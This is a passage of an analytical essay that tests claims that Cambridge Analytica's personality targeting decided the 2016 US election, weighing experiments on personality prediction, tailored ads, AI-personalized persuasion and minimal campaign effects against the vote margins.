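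Zuboff also gets some details wrong, in ways that make the operation look bigger. She says the campaign sent nearly six million versions of the "super predators" videos and similar advertisements to the citizens it targeted, but Channel 4 gave that number for all of the campaign's Facebook messages. She writes that the campaign's data scientists included people from Cambridge Analytica who had worked for Leave in the Brexit referendum, which the ICO's findings hardly support. She also says the leaked files contained the Facebook data that the firm had illicitly acquired. Channel 4's written report doesn't mention this, and the ICO had only suspected that campaigns used any of that data.

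Her better evidence of damage to elections has little to do with Cambridge Analytica. In 2018 Facebook redesigned the News Feed to favor posts that drew comments and reactions. According to documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from the company, its own staff proposed ways to slow the spread of inflammatory posts, and Zuckerberg rejected proposals because they might reduce engagement. Political parties in Poland and elsewhere in Europe complained that the redesign rewarded provocative, low-quality content, and said they now published far more negative material themselves. This is not proof, since the parties may want to blame Facebook for their own attacks. But the mechanism is plausible, and it works on the whole public without anyone having to identify anxious voters.

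Zuboff's most recent work goes further in this direction. In December 2025, *El País* interviewed her under a headline that presented AI as surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand." Her July essay for the same newspaper, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026), criticizes the whole industry. In its summary, the newspaper blames a group of corporate power brokers for a democratic collapse "on a global scale," a much broader claim than hers about Trump's victory. *El País* lists Google, Facebook and OpenAI among the essay's subjects, but not Cambridge Analytica, which neither the summary nor the essay's opening mentions. Even if she is right about the collapse, that would not show that Cambridge Analytica or the Deterrence group changed the result in 2016.

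### The right to the future tense

Zuboff also makes a moral argument that depends much less on these numbers. In chapter 11 of the book she defends what she calls the right to the future tense, a person's right to imagine, intend and bring about a future. She connects this right with promising. A promise is worth something because the future is open and the person making it could do otherwise. Someone who secretly steers another person's choices takes away part of that freedom. In 2022 Zuboff wrote that Facebook's interventions appear capable of overriding this right.

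It is less clear what the right protects when the influence fails. A voter who ignores an advertisement does what she would have done anyway, and her future is still hers. Zuboff can say that the campaign still wronged the voter only if the wrong lies in how the campaign treated her.

In 2019, the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone subverts another person's decision-making by exploiting its weak points. People can weigh the reasons in an honest argument, and they at least know what is happening when someone threatens them. Manipulators bypass people's judgment and treat them as things to operate. If that is what makes manipulation wrong, a campaign that looks for a voter's fears in order to secretly exploit them disrespects her even if it fails to influence her.

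Michael Klenk, another philosopher, argued in 2022 that manipulation does not have to be hidden. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when the victim sees what is going on. And plenty of unnoticed influence is harmless, like the music in a campaign video. Klenk thinks manipulators are careless, in that they want a certain effect and don't much care whether their methods help the other person see reasons for it.

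On his view, the secrecy Zuboff stresses matters less than what the advertisement gives the voter to think about. Clinton did use the phrase "super predators" in a 1996 speech. A Black voter who saw the clip and stayed home may have had a reason to, and Zuboff's description of her as a case of "remote behavioral actuation" is a little condescending. Zuboff calls the videos doctored, which would make them deceptive, but Rabkin and colleagues do not describe them that way.

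Although the voter could judge the clip for herself, the campaign hid from her that it had put her on a list of people it hoped would stay home. If she had known, she might have voted just to spite the campaign.

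## Does targeting voters by personality change votes?

Personality targeting can win votes only if a campaign can estimate strangers' traits with some accuracy, messages fitted to those traits persuade better than ordinary messages, and campaign messages can change votes at all. Researchers have tested each of these conditions separately. Cambridge Analytica never published an experiment that tested its whole method on real votes.

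### How well do likes predict personality?

Psychologists usually report the accuracy of personality predictions as a correlation between predicted scores and questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. In 2013 Kosinski and his co-authors studied over 58,000 Facebook users and got correlations between 0.29 and 0.43 for the five traits, according to *Toward Psychoinformatics*. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reached 0.56 with 86,220 volunteers, compared with 0.49 for friends who filled in a questionnaire about the same people, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*.

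A prediction doesn't have to be very accurate to beat the friends' judgments. For a prediction with correlation *r*, the typical error is √(1 − *r*²) times the error from assuming that everybody is average. A correlation of 0.4 makes the error 8 percent smaller, and even a correlation of 0.56 makes it only 17 percent smaller.

Aleksandr Kogan, who made the firm's personality scores, sharply criticized them after the scandal broke. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), he estimated that the scores were right about all five traits for 1 percent of people and wrong about all five for 6 percent. He added that they were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming everyone is average on every trait.

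That last statement sounds impossible if the model has any skill. Kogan explained it to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee with the example of guessing Americans' ages. Random guesses would be off by about 27 years, and guessing the average age, 41, for everyone would be off by 19. A model as accurate as his personality model would be off by 18 years, but it would label nearly everyone middle-aged. If he stretched its guesses to cover the real age range, they would be off by 22.

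His figures fit a correlation of about 0.3, since 19 × √(1 − 0.32²) ≈ 18. That is near the bottom of the range Kosinski found, so Kogan's work was unimpressive but not unusually bad.

However, a campaign only needs to find a group of people who are more anxious or more outgoing than average, not everyone's exact score. If the scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.32, about two-thirds of the people in the top fifth of predicted scores are above average on the trait, compared with half of a random group. The campaign's message would still be wrong for about a third of the people it targets.

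### Do matched messages persuade better?

The best-known field test of personality targeting used ads for cosmetics and phone games. Sandra Matz, Kosinski, Gideon Nave and Stillwell published it in 2017 as *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers picked pages whose fans tended to score high or low on a trait and advertised to those fans. For a beauty retailer, they told extraverts to dance like no one's watching and introverts that beauty doesn't have to shout. Their three campaigns reached over 3.5 million people. Ads matched to personality got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

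Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson replied in 2018 that the study's design could not isolate the effect of matching ads to personality. The original researchers had not randomly assigned people to ads. Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw which ad, and it shows ads more often to people it predicts will respond. If young women were more likely to click on the dancing ad, for example, the software might have shown it to more of them. The introverts who saw that ad would then not be comparable with the introverts who saw the quiet one, and a difference in sales might come from differences between the two groups rather than from the match.

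Matz and her colleagues answered that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because the software would have had to favor the matched ad in audience after audience. But random assignment would have ruled out this explanation, and without it the 50 percent figure is hard to trust.

The 50 percent figure also applies to very few purchases. Kogan (2018), in *Testimony of Dr Aleksandr Kogan*, told a US Senate subcommittee about the only paper he knew of that had tailored Facebook ads to personality, presumably this one. Fewer than 1 in 100 people who saw an ad clicked on it, and fewer than 5 in 100 of those bought anything, which is fewer than 5 buyers for every 10,000 people. Kosinski was bolder, telling the Stanford Graduate School of Business that psychological targeting was "not only possible but effective" as a tool of mass persuasion.

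Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested whether political ads are more persuasive when they match the reader's personality. They used a language model to score how much each of ten political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain would appeal to people high in openness. Participants, 440 in the first study and 804 in the second, rated each ad's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and completed an openness questionnaire. For each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and ad, the rating fell by 0.07 points in the first study and 0.08 in the second.

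The researchers acknowledge that these effects are tiny but argue that they add up. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would push 2,490 of every 100,000 people past the midpoint of the scale.

Those 2,490 people went from rating an ad just below the middle of the scale to rating it just above, but they did not change their votes. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions, a real but loose connection. They also had each participant's questionnaire answers, which a campaign would not have. The gain from matching shrinks roughly in line with the accuracy of the personality scores, so scores like Kogan's would shift about 800 people rather than 2,490.

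### How much does the extra data add?

Even if matching ads to personality works, it may not work better than showing everyone the campaign's best ad. That depends on how differently people respond to the same ads. If one ad persuades both anxious and calm voters best, knowing who is anxious doesn't help the campaign choose an ad.

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues made this comparison directly in 2023. According to *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News, 2023), they first showed video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income to over 23,000 people to learn which ads worked on whom. They then randomly assigned over 5,000 other people to see no ad, a random ad, the best ad overall, or an ad that a model picked for them based on one to four personal characteristics.

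In the main experiment, targeting on one characteristic, such as party, was 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Adding characteristics such as age and moral values brought no further gain. The advantage of targeting varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment. These results are good evidence that targeting works, but little evidence that combining many characteristics improves it. A campaign can usually find out or reasonably guess a voter's party without taking anyone's Facebook profile.

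Language models, the AI systems that write text, have made it cheap to produce a different message for every voter, but experiments on whether this tailoring helps seem to conflict. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write messages based on political and demographic facts about participants. They reported that the messages persuaded people, but no better than the best untargeted message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Lisa Argyle and colleagues similarly found that a model's messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points and that customizing them did not clearly help.

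On the other side, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved toward GPT-4's position were 81.2 percent higher than with a human debater. That would turn an even chance into about 64 percent.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) is wrong to cite this figure as the gain from personalization and to describe a consensus that personalization is decisive. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people, so the 81.2 percent combines the effect of personalization with GPT-4's general skill at arguing. The literature is divided. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites Salvi's result alongside large studies that found personalization had little benefit over a strong generic prompt.

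Researchers disagree partly because they compare matched messages with different things. Simchon and colleagues compared them with mismatched messages, which may do worse than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that messages personalized for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalized messages beat generic ones in only one. Comparing matched with mismatched messages counts any harm from a bad match as part of the benefit of a good one. For a campaign whose scores are wrong a third of the time, that harm would reduce the benefit of targeting.

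The kind of information may matter too. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, notes that matching a message to the reader's politics had no effect, while some studies that used psychological information found an effect. Those positive results often come from ads for consumer goods. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people who saw an iPhone ad written for extraverts would pay about $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation increase in their extraversion. iPhone buyers, unlike voters, have no party to guide their choice, so this result may not carry over to elections.

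In the largest comparison, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Further training for persuasiveness made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. These gains came mostly from getting the models to make more factual claims, some of which were false. Personalization added less than one percentage point. The risk from persuasive models therefore probably lies more in how they argue than in the data they have about voters.

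### Do campaign messages change votes at all?

Most of these experiments measured opinions about a policy within minutes of the message. A presidential campaign needs people to keep a changed opinion until election day and then act on it.

Kalla and Broockman (2017; journal version 2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments from real campaigns and ran nine of their own with an organization that canvasses door to door. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the pooled estimate from the earlier studies was a gain of 0.13 percentage points in vote share (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess was that contact persuades one voter in 800, which they consider effectively zero, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

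They attribute this to party loyalty and the amount of other information voters receive. By the autumn of an election year, voters have heard the arguments they care about, and most can follow their party without thinking much about the rest. Contacting voters months earlier seemed to work when researchers measured the effect immediately, but where they measured again later, the effect had faded.

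There are two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where the choices have no party labels. This evidence suggests that Cambridge Analytica had a better chance of persuading voters in Ted Cruz's primary campaign than in Trump's general election campaign, although Kogan told the MPs he had heard that Cruz's people were partly unhappy with the product. Campaigns could also sometimes find persuadable voters in general elections, but they did it by running large experiments during the race and seeing who responded.

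Kalla and Broockman's general-election estimate included only two small studies of online ads. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a larger one, with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. For six weeks before the 2020 US election, they removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users. They detected no effect on turnout, feelings about the candidates, political knowledge or polarization. Most of the presidential ads had gone to a party's own supporters anyway, and many asked for money.

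This shows that ordinary Facebook advertising in 2020 had little effect on the average user, but it doesn't rule out an effect on a small group that a campaign had picked out, such as the voters on the Trump campaign's Deterrence list.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) come closer to that case. Their experiment, with 2 million people, tested an $8.9 million program that showed persuadable voters in five battleground states anti-Trump and pro-Biden ads on social media for eight months. Average turnout did not change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned toward Trump, but the difference between the two groups was barely distinguishable from chance. Digital ads may therefore keep a very small number of the other side's voters at home.

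### What would it have taken in 2016?

Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by a combined margin of about 78,000 votes, and he would have lost the election without those states. For Cambridge Analytica's targeting to have decided the election, its effect would have had to be large enough to account for that margin.

Cambridge Analytica had personality scores for about 30 million voters. The three states cast about a tenth of the national vote, so suppose that 3 million of the scored voters lived there, that all of them voted, and that the campaign reached every one with a message fitted to their personality. Each convert counts double in the margin, so the campaign needed 39,000 of them:

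39,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.013, or about one voter in 77.

That is ten times Kalla and Broockman's best guess. At one in 800, the messages would have converted 3,750 people and moved the margin by 7,500 votes, less than Trump's lead in Michigan alone. At their most optimistic figure, one in 175, the margin would have moved by about 34,000 votes. If personality targeting then added the full 70 percent that Tappin and colleagues found for targeting on a single characteristic, the total would be about 58,000, which is still too few even with every assumption in the firm's favor.

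Keeping opponents at home is even harder, because each one who stays home changes the margin by one vote rather than the two gained when a voter switches sides. The campaign would have had to keep 78,000 of the 3 million from voting, or 2.6 percent, nearly nine times the drop in turnout that Aggarwal and colleagues estimated among Trump-leaning voters.

By this calculation, anyone who credits Cambridge Analytica with Trump's victory has to believe that its messages worked far better than campaign messages normally do. The calculation doesn't rule out an effect on the result, because the experiments come from other campaigns and a message that spread from friend to friend could reach people outside the 3 million.

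### Hersh, Doctorow and the replies to them

Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University who studies campaign databases, testified at the same Senate hearing as Wylie. In *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh*, Hersh (2018) wrote that the press had described campaigns as all-knowing in 2004, 2008 and 2012, and that the technology had never lived up to those claims. Campaign models that predict whether a voter is Black or Hispanic are wrong 25 to 30 percent of the time, even though names and addresses are good clues. He expected predictions of neuroticism to be much less accurate.

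Hersh also doubted that knowing someone's personality would tell a campaign much about their politics. He compared it to boat ownership, which is correlated with voting Republican. But once a campaign knows that a man is 55, white and living in a rich Republican town by the sea, knowing that he owns a boat adds nothing. In experiments with Brian Schaffner, Hersh had found that voters punish candidates who send them a message meant for another group, often enough to cancel the gains among the intended voters.

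In written answers after the hearing, Hersh discussed Wylie, who as the firm's research director was the person most likely to have seen tests of whether its methods worked. Wylie had told the senators that the firm "weaponized" data, but he had given them no such tests. The omission is telling because he produced so many other documents.

Hersh called his own view highly uncertain, since Facebook held the data that could settle the question, and he thought Facebook data could help with mobilization. In states where voters don't register by party, such as Michigan and Wisconsin, a campaign struggles to tell its supporters from its opponents, and people's stated politics on Facebook would help. Kogan's second delivery to SCL included likes for some 500 pages that the company had chosen, including some politicians' pages. If anything in the harvested data was useful, it may well have been those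 likes rather than the personality scores.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes the industry's sales talk. Technology companies tell advertisers they can control behavior because advertisers will pay for that, he says, and critics who repeat the claim with horror are still repeating it. He thinks much of what looks like mind control is companies finding people who already want a thing, lying to people, or owning the only place to look. Boing Boing (2020) summarizes his conclusion as a warning about monopoly power rather than any AI-enhanced power to brainwash people.

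The trials mostly support Doctorow about persuasion. His charge against Zuboff fits her later statements about 2016 much better than it fits the book's passage on Cambridge Analytica, where she calls Nix's claims boasts and does not base her argument on the firm's success. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, rejected the choice between the two diagnoses and blamed both surveillance and monopoly. Doctorow's argument about persuasion does not rule that out.

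One good reply to the skeptics, made by Simchon and colleagues, is that a small effect can decide a close election. The 2016 result partly supports this. A campaign that reached 7 million voters in the three states and converted one in 175 would have overturned the margin. But 7 million is half of everyone who voted there. Any rich campaign can buy that kind of reach, and the advantage it brings depends hardly at all on knowing voters' personalities.

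The other reply is that Cambridge Analytica is a poor test of what a platform could do. Kogan himself made the case to the MPs. He said a campaign that wanted to reach extraverts should give a personality questionnaire to 10,000 people, take the email addresses of the 2,000 most extraverted, and ask Facebook to find similar users. Facebook would draw on far more than page likes and would search its whole user base, whereas his scores covered about 15 percent of the population. He said his own project had been worth "literally, nothing" to someone who wanted to run Facebook ads.

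More data would make the predictions more accurate, though Kogan thought that even a lot more would not make them very accurate. It would not weaken party loyalty or keep the effects of messages from fading before election day. A platform can also measure results in a way that a consultancy can't, as Facebook did when it matched users to voting records in its turnout study. But it has no record of whom people voted for, because the ballot is secret.
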